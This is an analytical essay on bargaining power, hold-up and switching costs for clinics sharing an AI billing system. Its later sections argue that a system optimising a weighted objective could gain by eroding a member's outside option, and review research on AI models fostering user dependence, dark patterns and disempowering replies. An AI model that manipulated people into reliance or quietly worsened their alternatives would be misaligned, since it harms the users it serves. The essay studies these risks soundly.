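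A clinic's decision to stay shows that it prefers staying to leaving alone, but not whether it is better off than it would be if the system didn't exist. Economists often infer that a product benefits the people who choose it, but Bursztyn and his co-authors argue that this inference uses the wrong outside option when other people's use harms those who go without. So a provider can't prove that its system has benefited its members by pointing out that none of them has left. A low exit rate doesn't prove harm either, because members also stay in systems that everyone values, as the navigation apps show.

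### How often do businesses change AI provider?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence, using records of which AI models businesses call. The data came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The leading models and the companies behind them changed frequently. More firms used several models than before, but most still concentrated their use on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms try alternatives without relying on several models for long.

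Customers seem, at first sight, fairly free to switch between models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, found that apps commonly used several models at once and that new models gained most of their initial users within weeks. Some new models took business from rivals, while others mainly brought in new users, so a model's rapid growth doesn't necessarily mean that customers switched to it from a rival.

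Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter. Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), points out that OpenRouter's customers reach competing models through a common interface and so face relatively few technical obstacles. A company that has connected one provider's model directly to its own records may find it much harder to switch.

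Price differences have lasted even in the same data, where Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. If switching were free and the models were interchangeable, the expensive ones should lose most of their customers. Switching costs could explain why they don't, but so could brand loyalty, better support or differences that intelligence tests miss. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open models that several companies host, names two further influences on demand, the cost of migration and the work customers have already done to check that their applications run properly on a particular model. A clinic that switched, for example, would have to test again whether the new model codes claims correctly.

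Individuals appear to switch between systems more easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a tech-savvy sample, found that 82.4% of 170 active users of AI chat assistants used at least two, and it infers that switching costs are low. But people can start using a second assistant without moving anything out of the first, so using several doesn't show that leaving one is easy.

These usage records do not show the price of leaving, because they do not include what a firm spent on moving. They also track models, whereas a member of a shared system would have to leave the whole system. The provider of Ash's system could replace the underlying model three times in a year without Ash noticing, and Ash's records, links to insurers and agreement with Birch would all stay in place. Frequent turnover among models helps the provider, which can shop around, but it is little evidence of how easily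 Ash could leave.

### Can AI agents make leaving cheaper?

AI might itself reduce many of these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, software that can pursue a goal for someone with little supervision, could make it far cheaper to search for suppliers, negotiate with them and check that they keep to their contracts. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep bargaining long after a person would have given up. It can also write custom programs for jobs that previously weren't worth the effort, which might include converting Ash's records.

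Suppose an agent cuts the cost of moving Ash's records and rebuilding its links from 36 to 9. Ash still has to retrain its staff and pay the exit fee, so its total cost of leaving falls from 60 to 33. Over three years, Ash's outside option then averages 29 a year instead of 20.

Much depends on who runs the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and can take from one platform to another, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to its visitors. The platform's own agent may work better there because it has access to more data and tools, but it may steer users towards what the platform sells and make them harder to move. Ash would be unwise to ask the system it wants to leave to find its replacement. Platforms may also slow down outside agents or refuse them access, which would leave Ash with the provider's agent anyway. (Providers'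 reasons for making their systems incompatible are a separate matter.)

Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about predicting how AI agents will affect prices. The internet largely failed to make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same thing, although many economists had expected it to because buyers could easily compare offers. This was partly because sellers found new ways to make their offers hard to compare, and they may do the same to AI agents.

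Cheaper switching would not necessarily save clinics money overall, either. In the two-year model, if agents cut the switching cost from 20 to 5, the first-year price rises from 30 to 45 and the second-year price falls from 70 to 55, so the total is still 100. Clinics save money overall only where the early discount would have been smaller than the later markup, though they also lose less if they misjudge how hard it will be to leave.

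An agent that moved Ash's records for free would not get Ash out of the forty-one-clinic trap either, because the other forty clinics would still be using the system and Ash would still earn only 20 outside. Ash needs the others to leave too, so it could sign a contract under which it leaves only if at least twenty-five of them do. With at most fifteen clinics still using the system, Ash would earn at least 32.5 outside, slightly more than the 32 it earns now, and the remaining clinics would then do better to leave too. Farrell and Klemperer consider such contracts promising in theory but note that people rarely use them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it much cheaper to find out what people want and to enforce their commitments, which could make a joint exit practical for clinics that have never managed to organise one.

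## Who gains when one party can no longer afford to leave?

A clinic that can't afford to leave will accept any terms slightly better than leaving. When Ash's outside option fell from 40 to 10, the Nash split moved 15 a year from Ash to Birch, but the provider could also have taken some of that through higher fees. Whether Ash loses anything depends on how the parties bargain.

### How hold-up works

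Hold-up begins when a party makes an investment it cannot recover. Ash, for example, might reorganise its front desk around the system and train its clerks in routines that no other software uses. These are *relationship-specific investments*, because they are worth more inside this relationship than anywhere else.

The contract between Ash and the provider is incomplete. Nobody can list in advance every new insurance rule or software fault that will matter over ten years, and a court would struggle to tell whether support had got worse. The two sides eventually have to renegotiate, and by then Ash has already invested. The provider can demand part of the return on that investment, since Ash would lose all of it by leaving. If Ash expects this, it invests less at the start.

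A small model shows how large this loss can be. Suppose Ash invests x, which creates a value of 20√x. The two sides' combined net gain is then 20√x − x, which is largest when its derivative, 10/√x − 1, is zero. This happens at x = 100, where the investment creates a value of 200 and a net gain of 100.

Now suppose that the investment is worthless elsewhere, and that Ash and the provider divide the value evenly once Ash has invested. Ash pays all of x but receives only 10√x, so it chooses x to maximise

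10√x − x,

which gives x = 25. The investment then creates a value of 100. The provider takes 50 of it, and Ash keeps 50 − 25 = 25. The total gain is 75 instead of 100. If Ash had invested 100 in the belief that it would keep the whole return, it would have received 100 and gained nothing.

The discounts providers offer early on to win customers do not solve this problem. A provider that expects to take 50 later might pay Ash 50 to join. But Ash would still receive only half of any value its investment created, so it would still invest 25.

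Ash invests even less when investing erodes its outside option. Suppose each unit Ash invests reduces what it could earn elsewhere by half a unit, because its old methods fall out of use. Half of that reduction comes out of Ash's share, so each unit invested now costs Ash 1.25, and Ash stops investing at x = 16.

All this assumes that Ash can see the danger. A clinic that does not notice its clerks forgetting how to code claims may invest the full 100 and then lose much of the return to the provider.

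### Ownership changes what each side can walk away with

The economists Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a printing press. Its owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and recovering its purchase price takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, gaining almost $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better to keep printing for it. The economists expected firms to merge when the amount at risk was large, because hold-up requires two separate owners.

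Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among many suppliers. Once the buyer and supplier have adapted to each other, neither can easily replace the other. Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He attributed much of its cost to the haggling that follows and to the failure to adjust when conditions change.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, and Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, placed the harm before the bargaining, in investments that the parties never made. In their models, the parties bargain efficiently once they have invested. The owner of an asset decides how to use it in every situation that the contract leaves open, and keeps it if talks fail. Ownership therefore raises the owner's disagreement payoff and lowers the other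 side's.

If Ash owns its records and the software written for it, it can leave with a fraction a of the value of its investment. Ash then receives that part plus half of the rest, or 10(1 + a)√x in total, so it invests 25(1 + a)².

| Fraction Ash could take with it | Ash invests | Ash's net gain | Provider's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 36 | 48 | 84 |
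| 0.6 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last row looks ideal only because this model leaves out any investment by the provider. A real provider has to spend money adapting the system to Ash's work, and it will not do so if Ash keeps the whole return. Under the theory, ownership should therefore go to whichever side's investment matters more, which is not always the weaker side.

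### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The standard example of hold-up comes from the American car industry. In 1919 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, this exclusive arrangement was meant to protect Fisher's investment in equipment for making GM's bodies. Demand for closed cars then rose far more than either side had expected. Fisher allegedly exploited the contract by using too much labour, on which it earned the 17.6%, and by refusing to build plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

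Several historical studies published in 2000 dispute most of this. Ronald Coase, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found no good reason to believe a hold-up had occurred. GM had owned 60% of Fisher's shares since 1919, so Fisher was hardly an independent supplier, and it did build plants near GM's. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, attribute the merger to GM's wish to coordinate production and secure the services of the Fisher brothers. Freeland, in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that the merger made GM more vulnerable, because GM now depended on the brothers' knowledge, which it could not own as it owned their factories.

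Klein continued to defend a version of the original account. The dispute removes much of the support that the theory of hold-up seemed to get from its best-known case, but it does not refute the theory. Freeland's point also applies to the clinics. If only the provider's engineers understand how the system handles Ash's claims, owning the software will not by itself make Ash independent.

### When does a worse alternative matter?

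Everything so far has used the Nash split, under which a party gets less whenever its alternative gets worse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky reached a different conclusion for parties who take turns making offers and can leave for good. If the clinics are equally patient and have no alternatives, they settle on about 60/60. Suppose Ash could leave for 40 and threatens to do so unless it gets 70. Birch can ignore the threat, because Ash would be giving up 60 to get 40. If Ash could earn 70 elsewhere, the threat would be credible, and Birch would have to give it 70, but no more.

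This is the *outside option principle*: an alternative worse than the expected deal has no effect on the deal. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) uses the traditional names for the two rules, "split-the-difference" for the Nash version and "deal-me-out" for the other. The table shows what Ash gets under each rule, with Birch's alternative fixed at 40.

| Ash's outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
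|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 60 |

Under split-the-difference, each fall of 30 costs Ash 15. Under deal-me-out, the first fall costs 10 and the second costs nothing.

The case for ownership also depends on which rule applies. Under deal-me-out, being able to take 20% of the value elsewhere would not help Ash in the investment model, because it already expects half. Being able to take 60% would raise its investment from 25 to 36, compared with 64 under the Nash split.

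Deal-me-out did well in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, but later experimental results are more mixed. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the bargainers' patience, their outside options, the chance that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargaining was often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction when conditions changed.

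Dufwenberg and his co-authors tested informal agreements between people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. A version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation clearly performed best of the four models they compared.

Fairness may explain part of the gap between theory and behaviour. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would receive if they made no deal. Most earlier experiments had assigned these payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the sum to be divided, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

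Ash might therefore lose less if people negotiated the split than if a shared system applied the Nash formula, unless the system's designers had built in a fairness norm.

Even deal-me-out protects Ash from losing its alternative only while Ash can expect a good deal without it. Suppose Ash needs cash quickly and Birch can wait longer, so Ash would get 30 if neither clinic could go elsewhere. An outside option worth 40 raises Ash's share to 40. If the option's value falls to 10, Ash's share drops to 30. A party that is weaker in the negotiation itself therefore has more need of a usable alternative.

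Who gains also depends on who can leave, and when. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared bargaining in which only the person receiving an offer can leave with bargaining in which the proposer can also leave after a rejection. When the proposer can leave too, threatening to delay is pointless because the proposer can end the talks at once. Theory predicts that whoever makes the first offer will then get much more, and Sloof's experimental results fit this prediction once he allowed for participants who disliked unequal outcomes. A provider that can present new terms and cut off service as soon as Ash refuses has this advantage.

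### Gains to the provider and gains to the other clinics

Ash and Birch divide the 120 that remains after they pay the provider. Suppose they earn 140 before fees, the provider would get nothing without them, and all three must agree to create the extra value. Each clinic's alternative is worth 40, so the surplus is 60, and an equal three-way split gives each party 20 more than its alternative. The table shows what happens when Ash's alternative falls to 10.

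| Situation | Ash | Birch | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinics could earn 40 alone | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Ash could earn only 10, and the fee is open to negotiation | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Ash could earn only 10, and the fee stays at 20 | 45 | 75 | 20 |

When everything is negotiable, Ash loses 20, and Birch and the provider gain 10 each. A cap on fees stops the provider from gaining, but only 5 of the provider's 10 goes back to Ash, and the other 5 goes to Birch. To protect Ash fully, the members also need a rule for dividing the benefits.

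Birch's larger share would appear in the accounts, but a provider's gain can be harder to see. The provider can leave the fee at 20 and gain through the terms of service instead, for example by claiming wider rights to use Ash's data.

### When dependence runs both ways

Ash loses because its alternative has worsened and Birch's has not. If Birch's alternative also fell to 10, the Nash split would return to 60/60. Each clinic would know that they could harm each other equally. This would protect their shares but not their safety, because if the system failed they would earn 20 between them instead of the 80 they would have earned before either alternative worsened.

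Providers can depend on their customers too. A provider that has built software only for Ash, or relies on Ash's clerks to correct its mistakes, loses something if Ash leaves. It may also worry that other clinics will stay away if they hear it has treated Ash badly.

This restraint lasts only as long as the need for Ash does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that social systems serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation, and that AI weakens this "implicit alignment" as it replaces human work and thinking. People could lose influence through many small shifts, without any single leap in what AI can do.

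In the clinics' case, suppose the system learns enough from Ash's staff that Birch could earn 100 by using it without Ash, while Ash could earn only 10 alone. The Nash split of the 120 then gives Ash 15 and Birch 105. Deal-me-out no longer protects Ash either, because Birch can now credibly refuse anything below 100, which leaves Ash with 20. If Birch could earn more than 110 without Ash, it would have no reason to offer Ash even 10.

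*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the system still needed Ash's clerks, Ash would keep some bargaining power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a narrower condition, that delegating a great deal may reduce people's influence if they become more dependent on the system and lose practical ways to contest or replace it. Delegation alone would not reduce their influence. A clinic that hands over all its billing but could replace the system within a month is in a much better position than one that hands over half and could not replace it.

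Ash could also send its own AI agent to negotiate. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubts this would be enough, even if every agent faithfully served its owner. Richer organisations could pay for more capable agents, and a company's many agents could coordinate more easily than agents working for separate individuals. Kulveit still thinks personal agents would help somewhat. He also says nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the bargains agents reach, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

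### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 showed how much a customer's alternatives matter when a supplier threatens to leave. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which already owned the AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models. It proposed a cutoff of 12 November, which gave Cursor the maximum notice under the contract. Until then, Cursor would receive no new OpenAI models, including the forthcoming Astra.

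OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

Cursor had plenty of alternatives to OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Anthropic's Claude models already handled a large share of Cursor's usage, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reported, and Anthropic promised more computing power for them. Cursor could also use its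 new owner's Grok models.

Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI through their own accounts. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that they would still lose several convenient features that depended on Cursor's connection to the models.

The 5% figure may understate what Cursor stood to lose. A programmer who uses an OpenAI model only for the hardest problems may still choose a coding tool because it offers that model. Truell also had a reason to play down the damage. Some of Cursor's other options were less secure than they looked. Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese open model and told US congressional committees that it would consider phasing out such models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

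The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now includes the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the deal places stronger protections on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so outsiders cannot tell who gained.

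OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. In September, the research firm IDC (2026) had interpreted the planned cutoff as a competitive move to strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If these guesses are right, the two companies needed each other enough to settle.

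Anthropic and SpaceX also have reasons to keep working together. Anthropic supplies models to SpaceX's coding tool and rents a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

This case shows that a change of ownership can put a customer's access at risk, though it was not a textbook hold-up, since OpenAI made no public demand for better terms and had a contractual right to cancel. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes an earlier case in which Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Ash could face a similar restriction if a hospital chain that competes with the provider bought the clinic. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks to replace the source of about 5% of its traffic. With the same notice, Ash would have to replace its entire booking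 and billing system and move ten years of records.

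## Who has a reason to make the alternatives worse?

When Ash's outside option fell from 40 to 10, Birch gained 15 a year without doing anything to cause it. If Birch had known this would happen, it might have helped cause the fall, and so might the provider. The shared system can also have this incentive, in the sense that a fall in Ash's outside option can raise the value of the objective its designers gave it.

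### The system's own objective

Suppose the system maximises a weighted sum of the clinics' payoffs, as in Critch's theorem, and the designers add the no-worse-off guarantee as a constraint. It then chooses u_A and u_B to maximise

w_A u_A + w_B u_B, subject to u_A + u_B = 120, u_A ≥ d_A and u_B ≥ d_B.

Call the highest value it can reach V. A standard result about constrained maximisation, the envelope theorem, gives the effect of a small change in Ash's baseline:

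∂V/∂d_A = −λ_A.

Here λ_A is the *multiplier* on Ash's constraint, which is never negative. It measures how much the promise to Ash lowers the system's objective. If Ash would get more than d_A anyway, the promise has no effect on the objective and λ_A is zero. Otherwise, V can rise by λ_A for each unit that Ash's baseline falls.

Let Birch count double, perhaps because it pays for a premium plan, so that w_A = 1 and w_B = 2. Only the guarantee then stops the system from giving Birch everything. Ash gets exactly d_A, Birch gets the rest, and

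V = d_A + 2(120 − d_A) = 240 − d_A,

which means that λ_A = 1.

| Ash's baseline | Ash gets | Birch gets | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 230 |

The clinics earn 120 together in both rows, but the objective rises by 30 because 30 has moved from Ash, whose earnings count once, to Birch, whose earnings count twice. Any lost earnings would come out of Birch's share, so each unit lost would lower the objective by 2. Cutting Ash's baseline by 30 therefore raises the objective as long as it reduces the clinics' combined earnings by less than 15 a year.

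This incentive exists only if the constraint binds and relaxing it would raise V. If the clinics count equally, V is 120 whatever the baselines are, so lowering them gains nothing. If Ash counts double instead, Birch's alternative is the one at risk. A system that gave less weight to further gains for a clinic already doing well might choose 60/60, and then neither floor of 40 would bind.

The system must also be able to affect d_A. It can if the baseline is Ash's current outside option rather than a frozen one, because the system decides how to store Ash's records and which tasks to leave to Ash's clerks. Finally, the objective has to include the gain. Ash's alternative takes years to decline, so an objective that covers only this month's appointments gives the system no reason to cause that decline.

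Replacing the weighted sum with Nash's rule doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the system's score is the product of the clinics' gains over their current alternatives. With both alternatives at 40, the best score is 20 × 20 = 400. If Ash's alternative falls to 10, the best score rises to 35 × 35 = 1,225, and if both fall to 10, it rises to 50 × 50 = 2,500, though the clinics still earn 120 in total. Nash's rule was meant for dividing gains from a given disagreement point, so it is a bad target for a system that can move that point.

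### Charging people for what happens if they refuse

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted to own them, but both feared that someone else would get them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million towards dismantling its nuclear weapons and a similar sum in economic aid. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models sellers in this position, who can earn money from people who buy nothing.

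In one model, a seller has a single object, and whoever gets it may harm the others. Buyers can stay out of the sale, but they can still be harmed if someone else gets the object, so the seller's plans determine how bad it is to refuse. The seller earns most by threatening to give the object to whichever buyer would hurt the refuser most. Each buyer will then pay up to the full amount of that harm to avoid it.

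A provider could do the same with an upgrade that steers new patients to the clinic that has it. Suppose the upgrade makes that clinic 30 better off and the other 50 worse off. The provider announces that if one clinic refuses to take part, the other will get the upgrade.

| Provider's choice | Ash pays | Birch pays | Provider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the upgrade to Birch | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Sell it to nobody | 50 | 50 | 100 |

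Birch would pay 80 in the first case, 30 to have the upgrade and 50 to keep Ash from getting it. But the provider does better by selling the upgrade to neither clinic and charging both for withholding it. Either way, each clinic ends up 50 worse off than if nobody had invented the upgrade. The provider could still truthfully tell each clinic that it would have done no better by refusing on its own.

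In another version of the model, buyers know things the seller doesn't. The formula for the seller's expected revenue subtracts each refuser's expected payoff, so the seller gains one unit for every unit that payoff falls. This is the same relationship as in the system's objective above, with a multiplier of 1.

Jehiel and colleagues make the strong assumption that the seller can commit to its plan. Once the clinics had paid their 100, the provider could earn another 30 by selling the upgrade to one of them after all, and a clinic that expected this wouldn't pay. The threat also works only if the product harms clinics that go without it, as a booking system that ranks clinics for patients can. Software that only codes insurance claims doesn't harm the clinic next door.

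The clinics would lose nothing if both refused to take part. But each would then be tempted to take part alone, because in the model a lone buyer gets the object for slightly less than it is worth to her. They could pay each other to keep refusing, if the law allowed it.

### Keeping rivals too small

If a clinic can no longer work by hand, its outside option is another AI provider. The current provider can eliminate that option without doing anything to the clinic itself, by making sure no other provider stays in business.

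A seller can make the alternatives worse by having customers promise not to buy from anyone else. Courts have long dealt with such conduct. The aluminium maker Alcoa, for example, had electrical companies promise not to supply its rivals. Aaron Director and Edward Levi, who began the Chicago School's criticism of these cases, argued that a seller couldn't profit from excluding rivals this way. Monopoly prices cost customers more than they bring the monopolist, so the seller couldn't afford to compensate customers for signing.

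Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, found a gap in this argument. Suppose there are 100 clinics, and a rival needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. Once 86 have signed, the rival will stay away. A clinic that expects the others to sign therefore expects no rival and gives up nothing by signing too, so the clinics may all sign. If every clinic expected the others to refuse, they would all refuse and be better off.

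The provider may not need the clinics to be pessimistic. Suppose that without a rival it earns an extra 10 from each of the 100 clinics, and each clinic loses 11. Compensating all of them would cost 1,100, more than the 1,000 the provider would gain. But it needs only 86 signatures, which cost 946, and it can then charge the other 14 clinics the monopoly price as well. This works only if the provider can pay some clinics and not others, as Segal and Whinston stressed when they revisited the model in 2000.

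The seller can spend even less by approaching clinics one at a time. Rasmusen and colleagues give an example in which 90 of 100 customers must sign to keep a rival out, each loses 14 by signing, and the seller gains 10 from each. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the seller would earn from all 100. But once 70 have signed, the seller would be willing to pay 20 more customers 14 each, or 280, to secure another 300 in profit from the last 30. Those 30 can foresee this and know that refusing won't bring in a rival, so they sign for nothing. The seller has then spent at most 980 to earn 1,000.

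In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) recreated this situation in an experiment. When the seller had to make all buyers the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could make different offers, it responded to communication by trying to divide the buyers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal offers. So forty clinics with a shared mailing list are not safe if the provider can negotiate with each of them privately.

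Exclusive contracts can also hold back a rival that already exists. White's *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier* discusses a model in which they stop an established competitor from expanding, even though the competitor has no entry costs to recover and the buyers have no trouble coordinating. White thinks this is often the relevant case in practice. So Ash might still find another provider to move to, but it would be one that has stayed small.

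### Working badly with everyone else

A provider can also make its system connect poorly with those of its rivals. *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 2000) studied this problem for internet backbones, the large networks that carry traffic between smaller ones. It found that, of two backbones, the operator of the larger one prefers a worse connection than the operator of the smaller one does.

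As a simplified example, suppose a system is worth 1 unit to a clinic for each clinic it can exchange records with, but only half a unit for each clinic on the other system if the connection between the two systems is poor.

| Clinics on each system | Connection | Value of system 1 | Value of system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | Good | 40 | 40 |
| 30 and 10 | Poor | 35 | 25 |
| 20 and 20 | Poor | 30 | 30 |

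If 30 clinics use one system and 10 use the other, a poor connection between the systems hurts the smaller system's clinics three times as much as the larger system's. A clinic that was indifferent between the two now has a reason to pick the larger one. If the systems are the same size, a poor connection hurts both equally and gives neither an advantage. The larger system's incentive to worsen the connection therefore grows with its lead. Crémer and colleagues also analyse "targeted degradation", in which the dominant network worsens its connection with its smaller rivals one after another.

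The economist Economides thought that backbone companies were very unlikely to find this profitable. In his abstract, quoted in the blog post *Economides, on the Internet Backbone* (2005), he cites public technical standards, easy entry, fast network growth and customers who often connect to several backbones. The last point is in dispute, because Crémer and colleagues report that their results still hold when customers use more than one network.

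The other points are more useful for judging a shared AI system. The provider has little control over how well rivals connect if clinics exchange records in a public format that any software can read, but a lot if it designed the format itself. A clinic also can't easily connect to two systems the way a website connects to two backbones, because someone has to decide which system holds the authoritative appointment book.

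### What Birch might do

Under the Nash split, Birch gains half a unit for each unit that Ash's alternative loses. That could make some otherwise pointless actions worthwhile. Suppose one clerk at Ash still knows how to bill without the system, and losing her would cut Ash's alternative from 40 to 28. Birch has no need for her, but hires her for 5 a year more than her work there is worth. Birch's share of the 120 rises from 60 to 66, so it comes out 1 ahead, and Ash's share falls to 54. (If the clinics bargain by deal-me-out, under which an alternative below the expected share has no effect, Birch has thrown away 5.)

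Nash considered a more aggressive version in his 1953 paper. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains from there. The *threat point* is the pair of commitments at which neither party can improve its final share by changing only its own commitment. One of Nash's axioms for this game is that removing some of a player's strategies never increases the game's value to that player. Erosion removes strategies from Ash by leaving it with fewer things it could do if talks fail.

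*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies cooperation between agents who can't communicate, gives an example in which threats do serious damage. Two players would get 3 each if they acted separately, and with that as the fallback, Nash's rule would give them 4 each. But the second player can commit to a different action if talks fail, one that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. The players still reach a deal, so neither loss occurs, but the first player now gets 2.5 and the second gets 4.75.

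The first player ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had if nobody had bargained. But this is 5.5 more than the threatened −3, so a guarantee that no player ends up worse off would be met by a wide margin if it used the threat point as its baseline.

Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. They require people to commit to something they wouldn't want to do when the time came, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. Birch probably couldn't convince Ash that it would wreck its own business out of spite. But hiring the clerk requires no such commitment. She will have left before the clinics next negotiate, and Ash may never learn why Birch wanted her. Quiet erosion is therefore a more realistic danger than open threats, at least between neighbours who expect to keep working together.

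### Do AI systems encourage reliance?

Nobody has yet shown an AI system worsening people's outside options in order to relax a guarantee. The available evidence is about how much people come to rely on chat assistants.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", techniques that manipulate users against their own intentions, often for profit. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including user retention. The tested models include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have long since replaced. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies how users perceive such patterns, including replies that draw people into longer or more frequent use than they intended. Neither kind of behaviour necessarily makes anyone's alternatives worse, since a person can chat for an hour more than she meant to and still manage perfectly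 well without the assistant.

In the largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. They also rated how dependent users seemed, from treating AI as one tool among many to saying they couldn't get through the day without it.

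Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A clinic's billing seems closer to software development.

When users did hand over decisions, they mostly asked Claude what to do or say and received a complete script, such as a message to a partner. They appeared to use the script with little or no change, then came back for the next step. Some of the most dependent users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, with a few asking whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits.

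One possibility is that a company intends its users to become dependent, because dependent customers stay. The study offers little support for that, and in some conversations with highly dependent users, Claude recommended other sources of help, which the users then avoided. But Anthropic employs two of the study's authors, and conversations would not reveal a company's motives anyway. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal documents, or from design choices that make leaving harder without benefiting users.

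Reliance could also be a by-product of training. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, and then reward the assistant for replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations flagged as moderate or severe. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. This kind of training could therefore encourage people to hand over their judgement even if everyone at the company would rather they didn't.

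This mechanism differs from the multiplier. Ratings reflect how someone feels about a conversation now, so they don't reward an assistant for bargaining power its provider might gain in five years. The multiplier applies to systems that people optimise for results over years, and to the provider's business decisions. Neither mechanism requires anyone to intend harm. If developers keep whichever version of a system scores best on a long-run objective, and scores rise as Ash's alternative gets worse, they will tend to keep versions that make the alternative worse.

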